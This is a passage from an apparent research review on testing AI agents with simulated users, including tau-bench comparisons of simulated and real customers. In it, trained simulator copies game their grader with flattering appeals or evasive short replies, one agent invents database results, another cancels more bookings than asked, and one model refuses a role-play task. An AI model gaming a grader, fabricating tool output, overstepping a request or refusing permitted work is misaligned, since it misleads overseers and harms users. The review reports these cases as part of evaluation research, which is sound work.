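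An adversarial test can give a failure rate if the tester knows how often people do what the adversary does. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) used Michigan driving data to count how often drivers in a given situation made each of 33 manoeuvres. They made dangerous manoeuvres more common at critical moments and corrected for this by importance sampling. Their data covered only motorway driving on dry roads in daylight, so the crash rate applies only to those conditions. Nobody has comparable counts for He and colleagues' simulated patients.

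Without such counts, a tester can still treat the behaviour that caused a failure as a new counterpart type and look for it in recordings of real people. Suppose a behaviour makes an agent fail half the time but never appears in 30,000 recorded encounters. By the rule of three, it could still occur in up to 1 in 10,000 encounters. At 10 million encounters a year, that would mean as many as 500 failures.

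## Making language models play users who differ from one another

A search can find a customer who makes an agent fail, but a safety test also needs ordinary customers, who differ from one another too. A language model can play almost any customer a developer describes, but without further help it tends to play the same polite, patient one. Some obvious ways of adding variety change little except the wording.

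### Setting up a simulated customer

A user simulator is usually a chat model prompted with a goal that the agent can't see (for example, to return a kettle but keep a toaster), facts the user would know (such as the order number), instructions on how to behave, and a rule for when to stop. After each reply from the agent, the model reads the prompt and the conversation so far and writes the user's next message.

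A simulated user's goal needs the right amount of detail. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that a simulator given a complete description of the task repeats it to the agent, while one given no goal can't be steered towards the task. They settled on giving the simulator a short summary and leaving the wording to the model. That works for general chat, but in a refund test the simulator also needs exact facts, because the agent can't find the order without them.

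The rule for ending a conversation affects which kinds of users can be simulated. The prompt in *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) ends the conversation when it reaches a natural conclusion or the user's goal is met, which gives an annoyed customer little opportunity to leave early. The prompt in *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) lets the user quit whenever the person being simulated would. It also separates a person's lasting habits from the facts of the current conversation, so that the model doesn't invent events to fit the profile.

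### Why an assistant makes too good a customer

Developers train chat models to be polite, thorough and helpful, and to keep going until the task is done. A model that keeps these habits while playing a customer gives the order number, the reason for the return and the preferred solution in one message. Naous and colleagues found that better assistants were worse at simulating users, so developers can't expect the next model to fix the problem.

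Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for this bias inside a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B. They had the model reflect on each of 720 real chats twice, once as the user and once as the assistant. They then averaged the difference in its internal activity between the two to get a direction that represents the user's role. Most of the 20 assistant-like traits they examined, including cooperativeness, lay in the opposite direction, though the relationship was modest. The model's activity also moved away from the user's role as conversations went on, so a simulated customer who starts out curt may come to sound like an assistant.

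Pushing the model along this direction made its messages shorter and more casual. To see whether it also behaved more like a person, the researchers had it play a student in maths tutoring sessions and compared its messages with those of real students.

| Share of messages showing | Real students | Ordinary simulator | Strongly pushed simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
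| Misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| A mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| A clarifying question | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

The push nearly corrected the shortage of misunderstandings, but it produced far too many mistakes and left the excess of questions almost unchanged. Pushing every student in the same direction can correct part of the average, but it doesn't create variety, and here it blurred the differences between students. When Jeong and colleagues gave each simulated student an individual style, the strongly pushed version showed that style least clearly more often than any other version did.

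### Changing the temperature or the model

The cheapest way to vary a simulator is to raise its sampling temperature, T. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the temperature changes these probabilities:

new probability ∝ (original probability)^(1/T)

Sampling temperature (T) imitates one person's variation from moment to moment, mostly in wording, rather than the differences between people. Suppose the agent opens the wrong order, and the simulated customer's next word determines whether she objects. If the model gives objecting a probability of 2% at T = 1, she objects 0.04% of the time at T = 0.5 and never at T = 0. Raising T to 2 increases the figure to 12.5%, but every simulated customer still has the same chance of objecting, whereas some real customers would object nearly every time and others hardly ever.

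*DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) measured how much varying the simulated user's wording affects security. Its 35 tasks check whether an agent breaks a rule, for instance by giving a refund without verifying the customer's identity. GPT-4o-mini played the user at three temperatures, with nine agents and a total of 1,575 runs at each temperature. The agents failed the security checks in 28.4% of runs at T = 0, 28.1% at 0.5 and 27.0% at 1.0. Chance could explain these differences, although the runs are too few to rule out a true difference of four or five points. Wording did matter in the tasks about confidential customer records, where the failure rate fell by 15 points from T = 0 to T = 1.0.

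We would expect these similar totals if random wording doesn't create a different person, but they don't prove that it doesn't. Many of the attacks came from poisoned documents or colleagues' notes, so even a very different user might not have changed the result. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (Özkan, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It had language models answer survey questions as individual Turkish respondents, and the spread of their answers stayed at about half the human spread at every temperature from 0.3 to 1.3.

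Swapping the model that plays the user has a larger effect. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested one agent on the same 114 tau-bench shopping tasks with six models as the customer and no instructions about personality. The agent succeeded in 50.9% of tasks when GPT-5-mini was the customer and 77.2% when GPT-4o was. Three of the models typically wrote 120 to 220 characters per message, and the others wrote 370 to 490. These differences come from how companies trained their models, so they don't represent any known difference between people. All six models were also cooperative by default.

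Simulating users with a second model is still a useful way to check whether a result depends on the simulator, but the tester has to read the conversations. In *MIMESIS* (2026), Claude Opus refused to play the user in a persuasion task, and the agents got scores of zero that had nothing to do with their ability.

### Prescribing difficult behaviour

Developers can also specify exactly how a difficult customer behaves. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) started with a cooperative customer played by GPT-4.1-mini and used further language-model steps to make it difficult in four ways. They tested five agents on 89 booking tasks from MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about trains, hotels and restaurants, and on 157 tasks from tau-bench.

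| What the customer does | How the simulator produces it | Average relative fall in success |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for services the agent can't provide | Three impossible requests join the original goal | 12% |
| Goes off topic | A random persona supplies remarks, and the customer complains if the agent ignores them | 29% |
| Loses patience | Each failure or delay makes abuse, threats or demands to hurry more likely | 11% |
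| Writes incomplete messages | The program shortens messages or cuts them off midway | 18% |

The exact figure for going off topic is 29.1%, which, like the others, is relative to success with cooperative customers. The average fall was about 11 percentage points. Weak agents strongly affect the relative figure. GPT-4.1-nano's success rate on tau-bench, for example, fell only from 12.0% to 6.8%, but that was a relative drop of 43%.

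On the booking tasks, off-topic remarks reduced GPT-4.1-mini's success rate only from 92.7% to 89.3%, but they reduced GPT-4.1-nano's from 23.6% to 9.8%. GPT-4.1-nano drew the most complaints for ignoring the remarks, and it often ran out of the 30 steps allowed. Impatient customers made every agent apologise much more, which also used up steps. When customers asked for impossible services, Qwen3-235b-a22b more often made up the results of database queries. The success rate is based only on the final state of the database, so it doesn't measure how many customers received false information or were harmed.

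Each script reproduces one way people differ: what they expect of the agent, how much they like to chat, how quickly they lose their temper, or how much effort they put into writing. The scripts don't show how common such people are. Shim and colleagues also made sure that every customer eventually supplied all the necessary information, repeating any conversation where one didn't. This isolates the effect of the customer's manner, but it leaves out customers who can't supply a necessary detail, such as an order number.

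They also dropped eight tau-bench tasks in which the right response was to hand the customer over to a human, because agents handed over difficult customers too readily. In a safety test, handing over a confused customer may be much better than guessing, so the tester should count handovers separately from harmful failures.

### When written directions have too much effect

A simpler method is to only describe the behaviour in the prompt. Shim and colleagues found that this often made the simulated customers too easy for the agent to handle. When customers both went off topic and wrote incomplete messages, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 87.6% of booking tasks with the description-only simulator and 76.1% with the full system.

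Zhu and colleagues found the opposite problem with some models. Tau-bench's original tasks contain instructions such as "You are extremely distraught". Given this one, Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions for sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o just wrote that it was upset. With such instructions, GPT-5-mini's average message grew from 514 to 1,218 characters, and its rate of frustration words rose from 2.1% to 16.7%. GPT-4o's rate rose only from 0.9% to 1.2%. The same description can thus produce a mild customer with one model and a caricature with another, which makes test results hard to compare.

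Removing the directions raised the agent's success rate on shopping tasks from 61.4% to 68.4%, averaged over the six simulators, but made almost no difference on airline tasks. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the directions had made the shopping tasks artificially difficult. Some of that difficulty may have been realistic, since real customers get upset and insist on things.

### Why many personas can still be alike

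A persona usually describes who someone is and leaves the model to work out how that person would behave. A developer can write thousands of personas that vary in age, job, politics and temperament, but Wu and colleagues point out that the simulated users may still behave alike.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, call the loss of variety "persona collapse". They gave eight language models the same 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes, and had them answer a 44-question personality questionnaire. They compared these answers with those of 2,058 Americans. Each set of answers is a point in a 44-dimensional space, so they could check how well the simulated people filled the region that real people occupy.

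To measure coverage, they drew a sphere around each real person that just reached her k-th nearest human neighbour. Coverage is the share of these spheres that contain at least one simulated person:

coverage = (1/N) × Σ 1[dⱼ ≤ rⱼ]

Here N is the number of real people, rⱼ is the radius of person j's sphere, dⱼ is the distance from that person to the nearest simulated person, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If every simulated person answered like the average human, only the spheres near the middle would count.

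A population can reach many spheres and still be bunched up, so the researchers also measured how evenly it spreads:

H = Σu / (Σu + Σw)

Here u is the distance from each randomly placed point to the nearest simulated person, and w is the distance from each simulated person to their nearest neighbour. H is about 0.5 when people are scattered at random and approaches 1 when they form tight clusters with empty space between them. A third measure, complexity, estimates the number of independent ways in which neighbouring people differ.

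| Who answers | Coverage | Clustering (H) | Complexity | How closely personas are followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 0.93 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 |

CoSER-Llama-8B gave the neutral answer, 3 out of 5, to 83.7% of the questions. MiniMax-M2-Her produced plenty of variety, but almost none of it resembled the people in the comparison group.

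Coverage and complexity rose only slightly when Xiao and colleagues increased the number of personas from 50 to 1,100. A likely reason is that the models don't use much of each description, so personas that differ only in the unused attributes produce the same simulated user. When the models wrote self-introductions, they included the persona's gender 89% of the time and country 86%, but age only 30% and social class 23%.

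Following the personas more closely didn't solve the problem either. The last column of the table is the rank correlation between the level of a trait in the description (low, neutral or high) and its level in the answers. In every model where this correlation exceeded 0.9, people with high and low levels of a trait differed by 7.7 to 13.7 standard deviations. Xiao and colleagues' benchmark of 2, which personality researchers would call a huge difference, is too strict because they chose the two groups to be far apart. Even the top and bottom thirds of a bell curve differ by about 4. The models still went well beyond 4, turning somewhat outgoing people into extreme extroverts.

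Training on role-play reduced coverage from 0.47 to 0.16 when a Llama model learned to play literary characters, and from 0.64 to 0.56 in a similar experiment with Qwen3-32B. Reinforcement learning then reduced Qwen's coverage to 0.38.

The study is good evidence that a long list of personas isn't necessarily a varied population. It doesn't establish how today's largest models behave, since most of the eight models tested were open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The personas were deliberately unusual combinations of attributes, so even a perfect simulator wouldn't have matched the Americans exactly. Collapse also depended on the task. CoSER-Llama-8B was among the worst on personality but gave the most complex answers to moral questions. Someone testing a refund agent should therefore measure how much the simulated customers vary in what they do about refunds.

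### Asking for the whole distribution

Özkan's remedy is to have the model predict how a population would respond before simulating anyone. The developer of the refund agent would ask how 100 customers would react if the agent opened the wrong order. If the model predicts that 50 would object, 30 would ask a question and 20 would say nothing, the developer assigns these reactions to simulated customers in those proportions, matching each to a suitable profile.

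Özkan had a model play 40 characters based on real survey respondents, each choosing separately. The most popular option got 69% of the choices on average, compared with 36% when the model estimated the whole distribution. Both figures come from a model, so they don't show which method is more accurate. A past election provides a more reliable test because the real result is known. The largest party won 42.6% of the vote, but 88.0% of the separately simulated voters chose it. The model's estimate of the whole distribution was close to the official result, though the model may have memorized that result.

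On real survey questions, asking for the distribution brought answers from three families of models 7 to 10 points out of 100 closer to people's. But it overcorrected the spread, which rose from about half the human level to about 1.3 times that level. A further adjustment reduced the spread to 1.11 times the human level without changing the average answer.

Personas that match people's survey answers may still not match their actions. In 60 simulated flight bookings, 80% of Özkan's personas chose the cheapest option, and only 32% of those with high incomes paid for comfort. Without data on real travellers, nobody can tell whether 80% is too high. If the refund agent's developer has support transcripts, reactions counted in them would be a better source than a model's estimate.

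### Building profiles from real conversations

Zhu and colleagues took people's habits from WildChat, a large public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o wrote a list of instructions for imitating each of 7,275 users, with quotations showing how strongly to express each habit. For example, one instruction is to use "hmm" to show hesitation, followed by messages in which the person did so. The quotations help keep the model from exaggerating a habit, as it can when given only the instruction.

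This method is meant to reproduce how long and how formal a person's messages usually are, and how much they reveal at once. In 600 comparisons with real conversations, a language model judged that the simulated user matched the real one on 45.3% of points with a profile and 24.2% without one. Technical knowledge matched 93% of the time in both cases. Adding a profile raised the average for the four measures of style and behaviour from 7% to 33%. The 33% may be too high, because some profiles came entirely from the conversation being simulated, although the researchers removed the quotations from those profiles.

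The profiles also made tau-bench slightly harder. Success fell by 3.2 percentage points on airline tasks and 3.5 on shopping tasks, averaged over the six simulators, though it rose with some of them. Tau-bench doesn't measure harm, but one of the new failures was clearly harmful. A customer wanted to cancel two reservations. The simulator, imitating someone terse, told the agent to cancel them "as listed", and the agent cancelled four. A real customer might be just as careless, but the simulator may also have left out a detail that anyone with a trip at stake would have mentioned. The tester has to decide which happened before blaming the agent.

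WildChat's users are mostly young and educated, and only 38 of the profiles belong to people known or estimated to be 55 or over. Two-thirds of the users contributed a single conversation, which is too little to tell whether someone is always curt or was in a hurry that day. Zhu and colleagues also left out conversations with fewer than three substantial exchanges, which probably removed many people who gave up early. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) describes a method that learns a continuous range of user styles and generates new users from it, instead of drawing fixed profiles.

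### Training models on people's messages

Developers can train a model to write users' messages instead of instructing an assistant to act like a user. Naous and colleagues trained UserLM on about 344,000 WildChat conversations. The model learned to predict a user's next message from the conversation so far and a summary of the user's goal, and to predict when the user would stop replying. The researchers got better results when they started from a model that hadn't been trained as an assistant.

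UserLM reproduces the mix of phrasing, effort and patience among the people in its data. Its opening messages scored 94.6% on a measure of vocabulary variety, compared with 94.0% for real users and 74.4% for GPT-4o playing a user. When UserLM replaced a prompted chat model as the user, GPT-4o's success on maths and coding problems fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. This drop doesn't necessarily mean the simulation is more realistic, since a simulator that garbled the problems would also lower the success rate. Varied vocabulary also doesn't guarantee that a simulated person behaves consistently throughout a conversation.

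In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried the same idea on a larger scale. They trained OSim, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 21.4 million interactions from 62 sources, including chats, online discussions and psychology experiments. Where a source didn't describe the speaker, a language model wrote a description from the first part of the conversation, so that OSim learned to connect descriptions with behaviour. They then trained separate copies on 23 tasks and combined what the copies had learned into one model.

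The second stage rewarded some tricks. In a social role-play, 20 to 25% of one copy's conversations contained statements aimed at the language model that graded them, such as a claim that the relationship deserved a perfect score. Other copies learned to give short replies like "I'm fine", which contained few mistakes to penalise. A developer who had looked only at the rising scores would have missed these faults, which the researchers fixed with a detector and new scoring rules.

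When OSim played the customer in tau-bench, it scored 93.2 on a measure of how users react to the agent, close to real users' 93.5. DeepSeek-V3.1, an ordinary chat model, scored slightly higher than OSim overall because it did better on other measures, such as how closely the agent's success rate with simulated users matched its success rate with people. Zhou and colleagues warn that simulating average behaviour well doesn't mean simulating any particular population well, and that their data came largely from English-language and Western sources.

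A developer could combine these methods by assigning each simulated customer a behaviour, in the proportions found in support transcripts, and having a model like OSim write the messages. The developer would then need to check that a customer assigned to approve everything without reading does so, and that the model's default tendencies don't make the careful and careless customers behave alike again.

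## What changes when real people replace simulated users

A simulated customer can sound realistic and still make an agent look better or worse than it would with people. The most direct way to check for this is to replace the simulator with people and keep everything else the same. Two research groups did this on tau-bench in 2026.

### How tau-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has two imaginary businesses, a shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. Each has a database and tools, small programs the agent can call to read or change its data. The shop's database holds 500 customers and 1,000 orders. The agent also gets a written policy that, for example, allows exchanges only for orders that have arrived. The simulated customer can't see the tool calls.

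In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the agent can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The only correct change to the database is a return of the bottle, refunded to her credit card, and the agent must mention both 54.04 and 41.64.

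A program can check the final database instantly because Yao and colleagues wrote each task's instructions so that only one result is right. To find ambiguities, they ran an agent more than 40 times on each shopping task and examined every task with a low success rate. Having only one right result makes the scoring consistent but rules out customers who don't know what they want. The program also doesn't check how the agent reached the result, so an agent that processed a return without asking the customer to confirm would break the policy and still pass.

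### 451 people as customers

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They role-played the customers in all 165 tasks, with three people per task, for a total of 495 conversations. Thirty-one language models played the same customers, and GPT-5.2 was the agent in every conversation.

People wrote much shorter messages than the models did. Their messages had three words or fewer 29.0% of the time, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. Polite expressions appeared in 15.3% of people's messages and 49.0% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o also expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did (14.6% against 7.3%). UserLM, which Naous and colleagues had trained on people's messages, instead expressed certainty too often (10.6% of messages, against 1.0% for people). It also put nearly twice as many order numbers, email addresses and similar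 details into each message as people did.

In a task about returning an air purifier, the human customer typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273" when asked for a name and postcode, and later couldn't say which order it was. GPT-4o, as the simulated customer, answered the same questions in full sentences and finished in three turns, while the person took eight.

The agent succeeded more often with most general-purpose models than with real people, up to 77.8% of the time compared with 63.6%. With 495 conversations, chance could shift the human figure by about 4 points either way, too little to explain the largest gaps. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate people, including UserLM, than with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following task instructions. That is plausible, since UserLM sometimes opened a conversation by introducing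 itself as a customer-service agent.

Agents may succeed even more often when newer general-purpose models simulate the customer. In *MIMESIS*, success rose to between 82.4% and 84.4% when Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the customer. With models trained as simulators, it stayed within 10.3 points of the rate with real people. However, *MIMESIS* names GPT-5.5 as the agent but reports the same 63.6% success rate with real people that Zhou and colleagues had measured with GPT-5.2. If the agents differed, a better agent could explain some of the increase.

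### Measuring the error in outcomes

An agent's overall success rate can be the same with simulated customers as with real ones even when the simulation produces large errors on particular kinds of tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent succeeds in 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones with simulated customers, compared with 80% and 30% with real customers. Both averages are 55%, but the simulation overestimates success on easy tasks by 10 points and underestimates it on hard tasks by the same amount.

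The outcome calibration error detects this. Seshadri and colleagues adapted it from a measure of whether a classifier is right as often as its stated confidence implies:

error = Σ w_g × |s_g − h_g|

Here g is a level of task difficulty, w_g is that level's share of the tasks or conversations, and s_g and h_g are the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers. In the example, the error is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 points. The error can't be smaller than the gap between the overall success rates if both use the same weights.

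The error is never zero in practice, because chance makes any two sets of conversations differ. When Zhou and colleagues compared their participants with one another, the error was 8.1 points. GPT-4o's error was 9.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 8.1, so some simulators reproduced the agent's results about as closely as another group of people did. GPT-5.1's error was 17.2 and GPT-3.5-turbo's was 33.9. The 77.8% therefore comes from one of the worst simulators for this purpose, and a developer who chose a better one could have come much closer to 63.6%. But developers can't know which simulator is a good choice for a new agent without first collecting some human conversations.

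### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combined outcomes with behaviour in a score from 0 to 100:

USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − E) + V] / 6

D1 to D4 measure how closely the simulated customers match people in style, in how they give information, in how they ask for and express clarity, and in how they react to problems. E is the outcome calibration error as a fraction. V measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. Each behavioural score averages several measures, and each measure compares the simulator's average m with the human average h:

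100 × 2 × min(m, h) / (m + h)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of messages and people in 15.3%, so it gets 2 × 15.3/64.3, or 48 points, for politeness.

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index, 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. The index is a poor way to choose a simulator for estimating failure rates, because E makes up only a sixth of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the smallest outcome calibration error of all 31 models but an index of only 60.3.

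The behavioural scores also don't measure how much customers differ from one another. If 15% of all messages are polite, every customer may be polite 15% of the time, or 15% of customers may be polite in every message and the rest never. Either population would get a perfect score against a human average of 15%. One measure covers variation, but only in message length within a single conversation. A simulator that played the same average customer 495 times could therefore get a perfect score for behaviour without including any very impatient or very confused customers.

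It is hard to make simulated users match even the average behavior of real ones. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona prompt based on their own findings and tried it on 50 tasks. They told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and get frustrated after errors.

| Measure | People | Plain prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
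| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages changing approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Outcome calibration error (points) | – | 18 | 29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The prompt removed some of the excess politeness but made the customer too uncertain and, despite the instruction to get frustrated, less emotional. More than half of the fall in the index came from D4, the score for reactions to problems, which dropped from 73.6 to 50.1. Some of that drop is due to the formula, which exaggerates small differences in rare behaviour. A fall in emotional messages from 1.3% to 0.7% lowers that measure by 30 points, although it affects only about one message in 170. The larger outcome calibration error is more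 worrying for a tester because it is based on the agent's actual results.

*CUEing User Simulators* supports this concern with 483 of the same human conversations. When Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite played the customer without a persona, the agent's success rate differed by 21 points from its rate with real customers. An automatic classifier rated customers simulated with a persona method called PPol as much more human than those from the other methods, but the gap grew to 34 points. PPol scored well because it was designed using the same list of behaviours as the classifier. The paper's own way of adding variety reduced the gap to 12 points. Realism scores are therefore a weak substitute for checking outcomes, and they can miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), four sets of tests failed to detect a simulated user that favoured one agent.

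### Four countries and two dialects

Seshadri and colleagues studied fewer tasks with a more varied group of people. They ran each of the 115 shopping tasks five times with GPT-4o as both customer and agent, and sorted the tasks into six levels by the number of successes, from zero to five. They chose three tasks from each level, 18 in all, and removed names and descriptions of mood from the instructions. About 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each did four of the tasks, with GPT-4o again as the agent.

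Before involving people, they tested how much the choice of simulator mattered. Across all 115 tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. *Rufus-Air* (2026) found a larger effect on tau²-bench, the successor to tau-bench. One agent's success rate on the shopping tasks rose from 57.0% to 80.7% when Sonnet 5 replaced Sonnet 4 as the customer. All four agents did best with Sonnet 5 in every kind of task. Their ranking changed much less than their scores.

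The American participants were adults of all ages, but those in the other three countries were all aged 18 to 34.

| Participants | Agent success | Outcome calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, all | 45.2% | 15.1 |
| Standard American English, all | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| – aged 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| – aged 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| – aged 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English, all | 39.4% | 20.3 |
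| – aged 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| – aged 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| – aged 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulated customer's success rate on these 18 tasks was 50.0%, because the researchers had chosen equal numbers of tasks from each level. That is almost exactly the rate for speakers of Standard American English, but 10.6 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The error of 11.7 points for the first group shows that its average matched only because large gaps at different levels cancelled out. Checking the simulator against that average alone would have made it look accurate.

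The dialect gap grew with age. After adjustment for other differences between the groups, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for the first group overall and 3.5 times as high among people aged 55 and over. But the design can't separate dialect from race, because everyone in the first group was White and everyone in the second was Black. The two groups' messages were similar in length and politeness, so the study doesn't show why the agent succeeded less often with the second group.

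The study found no significant difference between countries, but that doesn't show that one simulated customer can represent all four. With about 40 people per country, the study could easily have missed a true difference of several points. The outcome calibration error was also higher for Indian participants than for young speakers of Standard American English.

### Do the two studies agree?

Zhou and colleagues concluded that simulated customers make an agent's work too easy. But Seshadri and colleagues found that simulation understated the agent's success on the hardest tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones.

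Part of this pattern could be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by less extreme ones. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, which would make the task look impossible. If the true rate is 60%, the agent succeeds in exactly three of five runs only 35% of the time. Five runs therefore give a very rough estimate of difficulty, which is why Yao and colleagues used at least 40.

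A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. In tests by Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the shopping tasks, but its chance of succeeding eight times out of eight was only about 25%. This suggests how much the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose their true success rates follow a beta distribution (a flexible curve for proportions) with a similar spread, and with the average of 67.8% that Seshadri and colleagues measured for GPT-4o as the customer. New simulated runs would then give these results:

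| Successes in the first five runs | Expected rate in new simulated runs | Rate with American participants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 30.8% |
| 3 | 62% | 39.0% |
| 5 | 93% | – |

Regression to the mean could therefore explain about half of the 30.8-point gap on the hardest tasks, but none of the gap on the moderately difficult ones. Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulated customers overstated success on the easiest tasks in every country. Regression could account for a few points of that overstatement. The three tasks at a given level may also have been unusual. Under the same assumptions, the true average of three tasks with three successes each would typically be within about 10 points of 62%, so 39% would be surprising but not impossible.

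When the researchers told the simulated customer to be less polite and repeated the five runs, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level. Under the assumptions of the calculation above, about 11 would have moved by chance even if the new prompt had no effect, though the researchers took the change as a sign that difficulty depends on the prompt.

The two studies agree fairly well once the hardest tasks are set aside. On the other five levels, the agent's average success rate was 60% with simulated customers and about 48% with American participants, which is close to the largest gap Zhou and colleagues found. The hardest tasks may still be a real exception. A simulated customer who sticks rigidly to an awkward instruction may make the same mistake every time, while some people find a way around the instruction. Zhou and colleagues used much more reliable difficulty levels, based on the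 average over all their simulators, but the outcome calibration error doesn't include the direction of each gap, so it can't show whether the hardest tasks are an exception.

A tester can use one set of simulated runs to sort the tasks and a second set to compare with results from real people, so that lucky and unlucky runs in the first set don't bias the comparison.

### People playing a part

The people in both studies were role-playing. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that research of this kind measures simulators against role-players, and that tau-bench's simulated customer can't abandon the assigned goal. The participants were also assigned a goal, and they had none of their own money at stake in the order. Some real customers would care more and check every detail, while others would leave after the second question.

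Role-players can also fail in ways that real customers can't. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, and judged who was responsible for each failure.

| Responsible for the failure | With simulated customers | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

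Some of the customers' errors reflect real confusion that a good agent should handle, but others may come from the role-play itself. A participant who forgets to ask for the cheapest lamp fails the task, but a real customer who didn't ask for it probably didn't want it. The agent's success rate with real customers could therefore be higher than 45.2%.

In the other study, quality control may have had the opposite effect. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5 check whether participants had followed their instructions and kept only the conversations that passed. In a trial with 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 15, including six that a researcher had judged acceptable. The filter removes careless participants, but it could also remove people who behaved like confused customers, which would make 63.6% too high. Participants could also see some of the agent's intermediate steps, which tau-bench hides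 from simulated customers.

### Faults in the benchmark and older agents

An agent can pass some tau-bench tasks by doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent returning only empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks, because the correct response to an impossible request is to leave the database unchanged. In such a task, the agent passes even if the customer gives up in frustration. This flaw affects the study by Zhou and colleagues more than the one by Seshadri and colleagues, which used only shopping tasks.

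Simulated customers also make mistakes. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) found simulator errors in 40% of shopping conversations and critical errors in 12%. A simulated customer who gives the wrong instruction can make a good agent fail, so simulation doesn't always overstate an agent's ability. For a new set of telephone-support tasks, the researchers gave the simulated customer a mock phone whose settings limited what the customer could do and report. Critical errors fell to 6%, although tighter limits may also leave less room for customers to differ.

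People's judgements of success often disagreed with the automatic score. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that scored zero. Some of these agents may have found a reasonable solution that the benchmark didn't allow for. Others may have changed the wrong thing without the participant noticing, which would be a more serious failure than the participant's rating suggests.

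The agents are also out of date. Seshadri and colleagues used GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024. According to *XYEval* (2026), newer agents such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 succeed in 81 to 90% of tau²-bench's shopping and airline tasks with simulated customers. The gap between people and simulators could be quite different in size for these agents. They still depend heavily on what they are told, since misleading suggestions reduced GPT-5.5's success on airline tasks from 90.0% to 52.0%.

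### Success is not safety

Neither study measured harm, so a 14-point gap in success doesn't mean a 14-point gap in harmful actions. Seshadri and colleagues' breakdown of errors is a little closer to a safety measure. The agent performed an action the task didn't call for in 5.6% of conversations with simulated customers, 9.5% with speakers of Standard American English and 10.7% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. It chose the right action but got a detail wrong, such as which item to exchange, in 32.2% of conversations with simulated customers, 25.2% with Standard American English speakers and 39.0% with African American Vernacular English speakers. For Standard American English speakers, the simulation therefore understated how often the agent took uncalled-for actions and overstated how often it got details wrong.

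Even these figures don't distinguish harmless errors from harmful ones, and some of the errors began with a participant's mistake. To estimate harm, a tester would have to compare each final database with what the customer asked for and agreed to, count the unauthorised changes, and record whether the shop could reverse them.

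## Safety tests with simulated patients and people in distress

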